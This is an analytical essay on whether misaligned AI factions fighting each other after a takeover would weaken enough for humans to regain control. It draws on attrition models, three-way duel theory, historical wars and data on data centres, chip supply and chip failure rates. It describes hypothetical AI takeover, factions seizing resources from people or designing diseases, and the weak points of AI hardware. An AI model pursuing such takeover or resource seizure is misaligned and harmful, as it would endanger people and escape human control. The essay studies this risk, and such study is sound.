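This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that AI factions would exhaust each other, but it does not by itself show that people would benefit. In the model, people who join the fighting count as another side and are destroyed too. To benefit, they would have to stay out of the war and out of the factions' reach. The model also leaves out the possibility of a settlement.

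Kress and colleagues used Syria as their example. They cautiously suggested that its war would continue towards mutual destruction unless the parties reached an agreement or an outside power made one side dominant, and they thought Russia's support might make the Assad government dominant. But rebels led by a successor to one of the groups in their example overthrew Assad in December 2024. In a 2018 presentation, *Lanchester models of mixed & multilateral fights*, MacKay says such models are meant only to show how assumptions lead to outcomes.

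### The three-way duel

Kress and colleagues get a different result if each side cares only about reducing its own losses. The two strongest sides can then settle into fighting each other and leaving the weakest alone. This resembles the truel, a duel between three people. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams analysed truels in a 1997 article, which *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises.

In a standard example of a three-way duel, the players hit their targets 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Chance decides who shoots next, and the last one alive wins. Each player aims at the more accurate of the other two, who would be the more dangerous to face alone, so both opponents aim at the best shot and nobody aims at the worst. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* gives their chances of winning as about 30 per cent for the best shot, 33 per cent for the middle one and 37 per cent for the worst.

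The worst shot does even better if the players take turns in a fixed order and can miss on purpose. He misses on purpose until one of the others is dead, then gets the first shot at the survivor. If the two better shots are equally likely to go first, the chances become 33, 19 and 48 per cent.

Small changes can remove this advantage. In one of Kilgour and Brams's examples, the players hit 30, 100 and 50 per cent of the time and shoot in that order. The worst shot should still hold his fire, but the perfect shot then kills the third player and wins 70 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for the worst shot. If the last two players swap places, the worst shot becomes the favourite with 38 per cent, and the perfect shot drops to 35. Amengual and Toral also find in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* that when chance decides who shoots next, the best shot is the favourite over the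 widest range of abilities.

Kilgour and Brams also note that players with unlimited bullets may never start shooting, because nobody wants to fire first. AI factions that reasoned this way would remain at full strength.

### Whether the weak could stay out of it

A truel, or three-way duel, can explain why strong AI factions might aim at each other, but it is little use for judging how much the fighting would exhaust them, since a player who survives is unhurt. It also puts humans in a much better position than a real war would. In the standard example, the player in the humans' position is half as accurate as the best shooter, stray bullets never hit him, and he always gets the first shot at whichever opponent survives.

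Ferguson's formulas show how much each of these advantages matters. The changes below are illustrative. In every case, the worst shot still holds his fire until one opponent is dead.

| Version of the fixed-order truel | Best shot wins | Middle shot wins | Worst shot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Each shot between the stronger two also has a 20% chance of killing the worst shot | 41% | 24% | 36% |
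| The survivor of the first duel shoots first in the second | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| The worst shot hits only 5% of the time | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| All three changes together | 60% | 38% | 1.5% |

Letting people shoot first matters most among the changes to the rules themselves. They could do so only if they could tell the war was ending, find the winner's remaining hardware and attack before the winner turned on them. Stray fire could be a larger problem than the table shows, because people would be living among the factions' targets.

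The strongest sides may not shoot at each other. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* finds an equilibrium of a three-way duel in which the two better shots tacitly cooperate by holding their fire. This forces the worst shot to attack one of them, and the best shot then has the highest chance of surviving. The equilibrium requires the two better shots to act before the worst, and the usual equilibrium, in which they shoot at each other, remains possible. In the linear-law model from Kress and colleagues, a side that can beat everyone should destroy its smallest enemy first if all are equally effective, because that quickly removes one source of fire.

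Weakness also protects people only while the factions can see it. Huck, Leutgeb and Schotter (2020), in *How Trump Triumphed*, ran a laboratory truel in which one player seemed likely to self-destruct. The others aimed at each other, which raised that player's chance of winning. *Kinnaird's truels* concludes that a competent player in a truel should pretend to be incompetent. People preparing to retake control would have to hide weapons, communications and perhaps an aligned AI from factions that were watching for threats. If the factions noticed, people would lose that protection.

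### A quick victory or a drawn-out war

The AI researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano disagree about whether AI factions would fight for long. In an online exchange about why an AI might kill people, Soares did not expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that they disagreed because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believed. If Soares is right, the winner would probably keep most of its strength.

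Christiano took conflict between AIs of similar strength more seriously. Growing a few days faster could win an AI a much larger share of the world's resources if it had rivals, but would make little difference if it had none. Such a war could leave the winner weak, but it would also give every faction a reason to take resources from people. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

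Contests between AI attackers and defenders of different generations could help settle the question. If a system a few months more advanced can reliably shut down an older system's data centres before the older one can respond, Soares's view becomes more likely. If the older system usually survives and keeps fighting, a long war is more plausible. Soares's view is also more likely if one system sometimes jumps far ahead of the others. Christiano's is more likely if the leading systems tend to stay close in ability, especially if each faction needs months to turn better software into more chips and weapons.

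A long war would not necessarily weaken the winner. A faction with a clear lead could fight for a year to find all its rival's hardware and lose little.

### Capturing the loser's hardware

Lanchester's laws treat everything a side loses as destroyed, but an AI faction could capture some of its rival's chips and use them. A captured tank needs a trained crew and the right spare parts, whereas a captured data centre could run copies of the winner's own model as soon as the winner controlled its software and power supply. In a cyber war, taking over the rival's machines might be the main form of attack.

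Suppose both factions fight under the square law, and each immediately starts using half of the hardware it disables (an illustrative share).

| Loser's starting strength (winner starts with 100) | Winner ends with, no capture | Winner ends with, half captured |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87 | 114 |
| 90 | 44 | 91 |
| 99 | 14 | 53 |

In the first case, the winner finishes stronger than it began. Even in the last, where the factions are almost equal, it keeps over half its strength. If the factions could capture everything they knocked out, the winner would end up with their combined strength, however close the war had been.

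Capture also favours the strong in a truel. Amengual and Toral studied a version in which a player who loses an exchange joins the other side instead of dying. They describe it as a model of how opinions spread, but the mathematics also fits a war in which factions capture each other's hardware. When the players' accuracies are 100, 80 and 50 per cent and chance decides who acts next, the weakest player is the most likely to win an ordinary truel, with a 36 per cent chance. When losers change sides, that chance falls to 23 per cent and the strongest player becomes the favourite, with a 39 per cent chance.

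The loser could prevent some of this by wrecking its own data centres or locking its chips so that they run only approved software. It would have reason to if, like the sides in Kress and colleagues' model, it wanted to leave its enemies as weak as possible. But a losing faction that cared more about its own goals could offer to hand over its chips intact in return for a share of the future. The winner would probably accept, and would end the war with more computing power than it could have taken by force.

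## What weak third parties gained and lost in past wars between the strong

Attrition models estimate how much strength a winner keeps, but they leave out the people living among the armies. In past wars between strong powers, some of those people took control afterwards, while others starved or lost their land. The outcome depended mostly on how much the strong powers had weakened, what the third party still held, and how much time it had before one of them recovered.

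### Arabia after 628

The Arab conquests of the seventh century are the closest example of a weak third party profiting from a war between stronger powers. From 602 to 628, the Byzantine Empire and the Sasanian Empire of Persia fought the last and most destructive of their many wars. Persian armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt and reached the strait opposite Constantinople. The emperor Heraclius then invaded the Persian heartland with Turkic allies, and in 628 Persian nobles overthrew their king and made peace. By rough estimates, each side had lost 200,000 people or more, and the borders returned to their prewar positions. Persia then went through a rapid succession of rulers until 632, when a boy, Yazdegerd III, took the throne.

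The main campaigns of this war had bypassed Arabia, but many Arabs knew how imperial armies fought because both empires had used Arab client kingdoms to guard their desert frontiers. Muhammad and his first successor united the tribes of the peninsula by 633, and their armies entered Persian Iraq that year. They defeated the Byzantines at the river Yarmuk in 636 and, by the usual dating, the Persians at al-Qadisiyyah a few months later, where about 30,000 Arabs faced 50,000 or more Persians. Persia never recovered, and King Yazdegerd died a fugitive in 651. The Byzantines lost Syria, Egypt and North Africa but kept their capital, and by the ninth century they were winning back some land in Anatolia.

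Historians disagree about how much of this exhaustion explains. Hugh Kennedy doubts that Arab armies could have made any progress against the same empires in 600. Fred Donner gives more weight to the new Islamic state, which could organise and direct tribes that had never acted together before. Both may be right, since the empires' weakness gave every neighbour an opportunity, but only the Arabs were organised to take it.

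The Arabs also had an intact army, their own food supply and a large territory that neither empire had much wanted. In a war between AI factions, people would probably have no such refuge.

### Poland in 1918 and 1944

The Poles made two attempts that can be compared, against much the same neighbours. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided Poland among themselves by 1795. In 1914 Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary and a Prussian-led Germany. About two million Poles served in the three imperial armies, sometimes fighting each other, and roughly 450,000 died.

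All three empires then collapsed within about twenty months. Revolution broke out in Russia in 1917, Austria-Hungary fell apart in the autumn of 1918, and Germany signed an armistice on 11 November. On that day Józef Piłsudski took command of the Polish forces in Warsaw. The Poles had no state, but they had soldiers trained in three armies, an underground military organisation, and backers among the winners, including President Woodrow Wilson, who had called for an independent Poland that January.

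The Poles soon had to defend their independence. By August 1920 the Red Army was close to Warsaw, and they only just drove it back. Poland then stayed independent until September 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union, which had both rearmed, invaded it from opposite sides. The war that followed killed about a sixth of Poland's people.

In August 1944, as the Germans retreated and the Red Army approached, the Polish resistance rose in Warsaw, hoping to hold the capital before the Soviets arrived. The Red Army halted outside the city, and historians still argue about how much of the halt was forced and how much was chosen. The Germans crushed the rising in 63 days and killed well over 100,000 civilians. Soviet troops took the ruins the following January, and Poland spent more than four decades under a government that Moscow had installed.

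The Polish resistance of 1944 was at least as well organised as Piłsudski's followers in 1918. The difference was that all of Poland's strong neighbours had collapsed in 1918, whereas one of them was winning in 1944. People who rise against a failing AI faction could likewise end up only helping its rival.

### Growing while the strong fight

The Chinese Communists gained strength while Japan and the Nationalists were still fighting. By 1935 the Nationalist government had driven them out of their southern bases, and fewer than 10,000 of the more than 80,000 people who had set out with Mao Zedong's column reached safety in the north-west. The threat from Japan pushed the Nationalists into a truce with them, and in 1937 Japan launched a full-scale invasion. Japanese troops took the cities and railways of northern and eastern China but were too few to hold the villages in between, so the Communists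 moved into them. By the party's own figures, its membership grew from about 40,000 in 1937 to 1.2 million in 1945, and its armies from about 90,000 soldiers to 900,000.

In China, the Nationalists fought most of the large battles against Japan and were still losing heavily in 1944. After Japan surrendered, the Communists gained Japanese weapons in Manchuria, which the Soviet army had occupied, and they won the civil war in 1949.

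The Chinese Communists suffered their worst setback after showing their strength in a large offensive against Japanese-held railways in 1940. The Japanese army responded by burning villages and killing their inhabitants, and the population under Communist control in northern China fell from about 44 million to 25 million. The party avoided large battles for most of the rest of the war. Like the worst shot in a three-way duel, it did best while its enemies were fighting more dangerous opponents.

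Historians disagree about why villagers supported the Chinese Communist Party. Chalmers Johnson credited the nationalism that the Japanese invasion provoked, which would mean the war itself created the party's support. Mark Selden put more weight on the party's rent, tax and land policies, so on his account the party had to earn that support by governing.

The party's gain is also a poor measure of how the Chinese people did, since by most estimates at least 14 million of them died in the war. An organisation that claims to act for people can come out of a war much stronger even when those people are much worse off.

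Indonesia's nationalists had a shorter opportunity. Japan conquered the Dutch East Indies in about three months in early 1942, while Germany occupied the Netherlands. To win support, the Japanese let nationalist leaders such as Sukarno speak in public and trained tens of thousands of Indonesians as auxiliary soldiers. The Japanese also seized rice and forced Indonesians to work for them. By one estimate, 2.4 million people died of famine in Java in 1944 and 1945.

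Japan surrendered on 15 August 1945, and Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta proclaimed Indonesia's independence two days later. British troops did not arrive in force until the end of September. In those six weeks the nationalists set up a government and took weapons from Japanese garrisons. The Dutch later returned with more than 100,000 soldiers and captured most of the main towns in two offensives, but they could not end the guerrilla war. The United States threatened to cut off aid to the Netherlands, which gave up sovereignty in December 1949.

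Six weeks was enough because the nationalists already had leaders, trained men and a public that knew them. They also benefited from two things that a war between AI factions might not provide. An outside power had defeated Japan, and the same power could put pressure on the Dutch.

### Peru's conquerors fight each other

The Incas did not regain control of Peru even when their Spanish conquerors fought each other. When Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, the Inca Empire was just emerging from a civil war, and he used its divisions to seize power. Within five years the conquerors had begun to fight each other. Pizarro's supporters executed his former partner, Diego de Almagro, in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541. Rebels led by Pizarro's half-brother Gonzalo killed the Spanish viceroy in 1546, and royal forces beheaded Gonzalo two years later.

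The Inca ruler Manco faced divided enemies for about the last seven years of his life. He had besieged Cuzco, the old capital, with perhaps 100,000 warriors in 1536 and failed to take it. He then withdrew to Vilcabamba, a region of mountains and forest where he still had towns, farmland and soldiers. He raided Spanish roads and wiped out at least one Spanish detachment, but he never retook the highlands.

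In April 1538, about 700 of Pizarro's men fought about 500 of Almagro's at Las Salinas, near Cuzco. Prescott writes in *History of the Conquest of Peru* that crowds of local people watched from the surrounding hills and cheered when the two sides charged. Between 150 and 200 Spaniards died. When the winners rode off to Cuzco, the spectators came down and stripped the dead, but they did not attack the survivors.

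Prescott gives three reasons: the Peruvians had no leader there, recent defeats had broken their spirit, and the Spaniards in Cuzco were stronger than they had ever been. About 1,300 Spaniards were now in the city, nearly eight times as many as Pizarro had first brought to Peru. The civil war had killed some, but both sides had called in reinforcements, and fortune-seekers kept arriving. Two AI factions that built weapons faster than they lost them could also end a war better armed than they began it.

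Manco's own side was also divided. His half-brother Paullu fought for the Spaniards, as did whole peoples who had resented Inca rule, such as the Huanca and the Cañari. The Inca learned to use captured horses and guns, but they took about twenty years to master them, and by then the Spanish civil wars were over. Manco had died by then. In about 1544 he gave refuge to a few of Almagro's defeated supporters, who stabbed him to death in the hope of winning a pardon.

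Manco's sons kept Vilcabamba for almost three more decades, partly by negotiating. Gillen (2013), in *Rethinking Titu Cusi Yupanqui's Negotiations with Spanish Peru for Vilcabamba's Surrender*, argues that one of them, Titu Cusi, was seriously trying to get land, income and a pardon in return for giving up. He finds it too fatalistic to treat the talks as a way of buying time before an inevitable defeat, as historians often have. Gillen adds that scholars still disagree about whether Manco wanted to expel the Spaniards, rule under them or merely protest at how they treated him. Even if Gillen is right about the talks, Titu Cusi was bargaining for a good position inside Spanish Peru, which is much less than recovering control. In 1572 a new viceroy invaded Vilcabamba and executed the last Inca ruler, Túpac Amaru.

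### Hunger behind the lines

Third parties that tried to stay out of a war often did badly too. Persia declared itself neutral in 1914. According to *Persia/Iran* (Atabaki, 2016), Iranians were then ready to rebuild constitutional government after the revolution of 1905–1909, but the war undermined their reforms and deepened splits between political factions. Persia lay between Russia and British India and had oil, which navies were beginning to use in place of coal. *Typhus Disease in Iran during the Qajar Period (1725 to 1925 AD)* places Russian troops in the north, British in the south and south-east, Ottoman in the west, and German in the centre and elsewhere. A British diplomat quoted in *The First World War* (Away from the Western Front) wrote of "violations and sufferings not endured by any other neutral country".

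The armies did much of their damage without attacking civilians. In the south-east, British troops bought up the grain stores of a whole province. Russian troops blocked the roads in the north-east to all grain except their own. Both armies took mules and camels, so in many places moving grain cost more than growing it. Drought, hoarding and disease added to the harm, and famine lasted from 1917 to 1919.

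Most historians put the deaths from hunger and disease at about two million. Mohammad Gholi Majd argues for eight to ten million and mainly blames Britain. He assumes that Persia had 19 million people before the famine, whereas other estimates imply about 11 million. Ervand Abrahamian rejects Majd's total as exaggerated and attributes most of the deaths to cholera, typhus and especially influenza.

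Russia's collapse in 1917 removed one of the occupiers, but Britain moved into much of the space it left. Persia began to rebuild a stronger central state only after an army officer, Reza Khan, seized power in 1921. Britain and the Soviet Union invaded in 1941, and another famine followed.

The Bengal famine of 1943 is a less clear case, because Bengal was a province of British India and so belonged to one of the belligerents. But its people had no say in the war and little protection from it. Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 cut off a source of rice. British officials feared that Japan would invade Bengal, so they removed rice stocks from the coastal districts, along with tens of thousands of boats that people needed for fishing and trade. A cyclone struck in October 1942. War spending drove up prices, the authorities gave priority to feeding Calcutta and its war industries, and the government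 in London refused much of the shipping that officials in India requested for grain.

An official commission estimated 1.5 million deaths, the demographer Arup Maharatna about 2.1 million, and the economist Amartya Sen about 3 million. Sen argued that rural labourers starved because they could no longer afford rice, not because food had simply run short. He calculated that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and higher than in 1941. Mark Tauger replied that official harvest figures missed the damage from a plant disease. Cormac Ó Gráda also thinks there was a real shortage, and blames the authorities for putting the war ahead of relief.

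Four years later Britain, heavily in debt from the war, gave up India. Indians regained political control of their country, but too late for the people who had starved. A war between AI factions could likewise weaken the factions enough for the surviving humans to regain control and still be a disaster for most people alive when it began.

### What distance is worth

Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, measured how much a country's place in a war matters. They combined economic data for 60 countries with data on the wars fought since 1870, and used the locations of 1,737 battles to identify where states fought each other. A country counts as a war site if there was fighting within its present borders. There are 694 such cases, 225 from wars between states and 469 from civil, colonial and independence wars.

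For each year after a war began, the researchers estimated how far output, prices and other measures had moved from the country's earlier trend. The results in the table are for a war whose casualties (dead, wounded, missing and captured) equal 2 per cent of the war site's population.

| Position of the country | Output compared with trend | Prices compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| War site | Almost 10% lower after about four years | About 20% higher after six years |
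| Belligerent fighting only elsewhere | No change on average | Somewhat higher |
| Neutral, with imports from the war site worth 3% of GDP | About 2% lower | Clearly higher |
| Neutral, with no trade or shared border | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Countries where wars were fought did far worse than the countries that sent armies there, probably because military spending made up for the trade that the countries fighting abroad lost. Even countries that won a war lost output if the fighting was on their own soil. Judicial independence, the fairness of elections and the quality of institutions also declined where the fighting took place, and people would need these to organise a recovery of control.

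The size of the loss is uncertain. In a June 2024 draft, Federle and colleagues estimated that output at the war site fell by about 30 per cent and found that very distant countries could gain slightly. Their September 2024 draft, which covered only wars between states, put the fall at 20 per cent. The published version includes civil and colonial wars, which were usually less bloody, so the figures are not directly comparable. Federle and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect, because a weak economy can help to start a civil war, but their results hardly changed when they kept only wars between states and dropped six with short-term economic motives.

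People could not count on distance to protect them in a war between AI factions. Data centres, power stations and ports are spread across most of the inhabited world, so there would be fighting in many countries. A country without fighting could still depend on AI systems elsewhere for its payments, logistics and medicine. That dependence might be much deeper than dependence on imports worth 3 per cent of GDP.

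### Native Americans between European powers

For much of the eighteenth century, Native American nations around the Great Lakes and the Ohio River benefited from the rivalry between France and Britain. Each empire needed allies, scouts and furs, and each feared that a neglected nation would join the other side. Native leaders could therefore often get the gifts, gunpowder and fair prices they asked for.

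In 1763 France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi, apart from New Orleans. Britain had come out of the war deep in debt but with no European rival in the region, and its commander, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back gifts and gunpowder to Native nations. A loose alliance of these nations, in which the Ottawa leader Pontiac was prominent, captured eight British forts that year. It failed to take the two strongest, Detroit and Fort Pitt, and the French help it hoped for never came. Britain resumed the gifts and banned settlement west of the Appalachian mountains, but settlers ignored the ban. Their colonies already had more than 1.5 million people, and that population was doubling about every 25 years.

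Historians differ on how sharp the break was. Richard White's account of the region runs to 1815, because Britain in Canada later became a counterweight to the United States, much as France had been to Britain. But Britain was unreliable. In 1783 it gave the Americans land without consulting the Native allies it belonged to. In 1794, after American troops beat a Native army at Fallen Timbers, the commander of a nearby British fort shut the gates on the retreating warriors.

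These nations were strongest while the contest lasted, and they lost their bargaining power when the fighting ended. In the fisherman argument, by contrast, the weak profit once the strong have finished fighting. A stable rivalry between AI factions could also be worth more to people than a decisive war, if the factions needed something that people could provide.

In 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander compared humanity's future with this history. He described a world in which people hand over more and more of the economy to many AI systems, some of them misaligned, and end up as an expendable group in a struggle between stronger opponents. He asked why Native Americans still have some land and rights despite losing, and whether the same reasons would protect people. He did not suggest that the opponents would exhaust each other.

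One reason Alexander gave is that enough Europeans eventually objected on moral grounds to killing or dispossessing everyone. AIs might or might not have such scruples. Another is that Native Americans could still do more damage than their remaining land was worth. He thought people could rely on this only until AIs had pulled far enough ahead. He was least sure about the third reason, that other groups defend Native rights because they fear losing their own. People would have this protection only if some AI factions felt similarly vulnerable, or cared about people to some extent. If all copies of a model shared the same goals, a faction would have no minorities of its own to worry about.

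In Alexander's luckiest version, people would survive without regaining control. They would be poor and have little power, but would live under laws that also protected the AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, put the chance of something like this working at about 5 per cent.

Alexander also used the comparison to explain why people might not stop in time. Native rulers knew that Europeans threatened their independence, yet kept inviting them into local disputes. A leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for soldiers, his rival would turn to the French, and after enough of these deals Europeans controlled the country. He thought the United States and China might bring AI into key areas in the same way, each planning to deal with misalignment later.

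Around 1750, two rivals claimed to rule the Carnatic, the region around Madras in southern India. The French supported Chanda Sahib and the British supported Muhammad Ali. Muhammad Ali won, but he borrowed heavily to pay his allies and left a state that the British East India Company annexed in 1801. Manco Inca also sided with a foreign power at first, helping the Spaniards occupy Cuzco before he turned against them.

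The comparison works best as a warning about divided people who each gain from a dangerous ally. It is weaker as a forecast, because people facing AI are better placed than Native Americans were in some ways and worse placed in others. People still make the chips and run the power stations that AI needs, whereas the Ottawa could not shut down England's gunpowder mills. But European expansion took centuries, which left time for treaties, revolts and changes of heart, while Alexander expected the whole struggle between AI factions to last three or four years. European diseases also killed Native people in vast numbers without anyone planning it. AI factions could design diseases that killed people and left machines unharmed, and people would have no equivalent weapon.

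### The cases that lists of winners leave out

Third parties that profited from a war are easy to find, because historians write a great deal about new states and empires. Judging the odds requires counting the other groups that were in a similar position. The two exhausted empires had other neighbours besides the Arabs. The Avars failed to take Constantinople in 626 and never regained their former strength. The Turkic khaganate that helped Heraclius broke up within a few years. Jewish rebels in Palestine had helped the Persians capture Jerusalem in 614, and suffered expulsion and killings when the Byzantines returned.

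As the First World War was ending, between December 1917 and November 1918, eleven countries declared or took independence from collapsing empires: Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Ukraine, Belarus, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. Five of the eleven (Ukraine, Belarus and the three in the Caucasus) had lost it by the spring of 1921. The other six kept it for about two decades, but by the end of 1940 Germany and the Soviet Union had taken over all of them except Finland. This list leaves out groups that never declared independence, and the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire, of whom perhaps a million died in massacres and deportations during the war.

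How many of these eleven count as successes depends on the year chosen. Six look like successes in 1930 but only one does in 1940, although all eleven territories are independent today (Czechoslovakia as two countries). The later recoveries offer little reassurance about AI, because they required the Soviet Union to weaken and break up.

Statistics have similar gaps. Federle and colleagues had the population and price data they needed for only 220 of their 694 war sites. States that keep good records are more likely to appear in the results than poor or stateless peoples, whose losses may have been worse.

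A more basic problem with all these cases is also that the weak and the strong were both human, with the same abilities and needs. Indonesians could use a Japanese rifle as soon as they got hold of one, and Polish officers had trained in the armies of the empires they replaced. The Inca took about twenty years to master Spanish weapons. But people could not learn to think as fast as an AI, and they might be unable to run a captured data centre.

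Armies in Persia took the grain because soldiers eat the same food as peasants. But conquerors also wanted farmers and taxpayers, so they had a reason to leave most people alive. A self-sufficient AI faction would have no use for the grain and no reason to protect the people who grew it.

The strong powers fell when their own people turned on them, and this matters most for the comparison with AI. In November 1918 Germany still had nearly all its factories, and Russia still held most of its territory when its monarchy fell. Both governments fell because hungry workers went on strike and tired soldiers and sailors stopped obeying orders. The Persian king lost his throne in 628 because his own nobles turned on him. Copies of an AI that share the same goals would not get hungry and might never mutiny. Enemies of such a faction might have to destroy most of its hardware to bring it down. Poland's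 nationalists and the Arab armies had not needed anyone to do that much damage to the empires they replaced.

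## What the machines would lose

Whether a war could destroy most of an AI faction's hardware depends on how concentrated that hardware is, how long replacements take, and whether anyone is left to do the repairs.

### Data centres and their power

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city such as San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest in November was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic and which had enough power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824.

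Sites of this size are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, finds them through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. An AI faction could use the same methods to choose targets. Epoch AI has more trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts.

Most of the world's AI compute is outside the largest known data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* measures computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. In March 2026 the sites in Epoch's database had the computing power of about 5.2 million H100s, out of the equivalent of about 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. An attack that destroyed every site in the database would therefore leave about three-quarters of the total. A single faction could lose a larger share of its compute, especially if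 most of its chips were on two or three campuses.

Replacing a large data center takes a year or two even in peacetime. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest ones, whose builders had working ports, suppliers and construction crews.

Cutting off a site's electricity is easier than destroying its chips. Batteries and diesel generators can cover a short outage, but a long one shuts the site down. The large transformers that change the voltage between the power lines and the site are often the slowest part of the supply to replace. Manufacturers build them to order, some weigh hundreds of tonnes, and in 2025 American buyers commonly waited two to three years for one. A faction might avoid the wait by taking a transformer from a ruined factory or by putting gas turbines next to its chips, as some data centres already do. Attacks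 on the wider grid would also cut off power to the people who share it.

Cooling is another weak point, because chips that overheat have to shut down within minutes. Epoch AI assumes that an Amazon or Google site's peak power demand is about 1.2 times that of its computing hardware alone, and most other sites' 1.4 times, with much of the extra going to cooling. New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts on that basis. Much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where a small explosive could wreck it. But the chips indoors would survive, and the faction would recover once it repaired the pumps and fans.

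Network equipment seems fairly durable when nobody is attacking it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.051 per cent of the switches that connect servers suffered a critical error or crash each month. At that rate, fewer than 2 per cent would do so in three years. The long cables between sites are easier to damage, though a data centre with its own power could keep running without them.

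### Chip factories

Chip-making is far more concentrated than computing. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. It has made some of them in Arizona since late 2024, but most of its capacity is still in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

The companies that make the most advanced chips print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that do this. It delivers about 50 a year, and their mirrors come only from Zeiss, in Germany. A new chip factory takes at least two years to build, and often four. Each batch of chips then takes about three months to make.

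A few successful strikes on Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop every faction from getting new advanced chips for years. But each faction would keep the chips it already had, so humans' chances of regaining control would depend on how long those chips kept working.

### How long a million chips would last

Suppose, for illustration, that a faction has a million chips and cannot replace any of them. Records of chip failures in use give a rough idea of how many would still work after three years.

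The best-known record comes from Meta, which reported in 2024 on training its language model Llama 3 with 16,384 Nvidia chips. Unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Shilov, a writer for the technology site Tom's Hardware, calculated from these data that about 9 per cent of the chips would fail each year.

Meta's newer data suggest a lower failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. The chips or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. If each server holds eight chips, about 3.3 per cent of chips a year had such a fault. However, the paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, which is nearly three times as many failures per chip as in the smaller job.

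IBM's experience was much worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates between 2 and 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer.

| Record | Failure rate | Chips still working after three years, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | 3.3% a year | About 900,000 |
| Meta, 2024 | 9% a year | About 750,000 |
| IBM, low end | 2% a month | About 480,000 |
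| IBM, high end | 5% a month | About 160,000 |

The table treats every fault as the permanent loss of a chip, which is too pessimistic. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips over 55 days. The chips' own error codes identified ten of these faults, and for all ten Nvidia's instructions are to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server, not to replace the chip.

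The same few machines also tend to fail repeatedly. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines. When faults cluster like this, more of the other chips survive than the average failure rate implies.

Older supercomputers also suggest that chips can last. The blogger Goedecke looked at Summit, which ran more than 27,000 Nvidia chips from 2018 to 2024, and found no sign that its owners had needed to buy a second set. He also cites an online comment about a university cluster that lost fewer than a fifth of its chips in six years. At Meta's newer rate, a cluster would lose about 18 per cent over the same period. But Shilov reports that an unnamed Google architect expects data-centre chips to last only one to three years. Chips may also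 fail faster as they age, and none of Meta's or Lablup's records cover the same chips for long enough to show whether they do.

A working chip is of little use if the server around it is broken. In Meta's newer data, hardware faults of all kinds, including those in drives and connectors, caused 78 per cent of interruptions. If these faults struck servers at random, only about 14 per cent of servers would go three years without one. After three years, a faction with a million chips might therefore have as few as 140,000 in service if it could not repair anything, but could have 900,000 if it had good repair crews. The lower figure is a worst case, because software can restart many machines without anyone touching them.

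Even a well-staffed system needs regular attention. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 chips. Its servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time, but one fault took 23 hours to clear, and a memory error persisted for 17 days because the monitoring did not prompt anyone to reset the chip. Cui and colleagues estimate that a larger system would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to keep running without interruption when parts fail.

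Ordinary wear would therefore do little within three years to exhaust a faction that could still make repairs. Its enemies would have to destroy its hardware or stop the repairs.

### What drones did to data centres in the Gulf

Iran attacked several commercial data centres in early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with it. The sites belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Fortune (2026) reported that drones directly struck two of them in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

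AWS said the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. It divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept separate so that one zone can fail without the others. According to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, the attack seriously impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they relied on the damaged zones.

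Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a long recovery from the start. Six months later, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. AWS had also concluded that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. It was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for reopening. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the Emirates were considering putting data centres underground.

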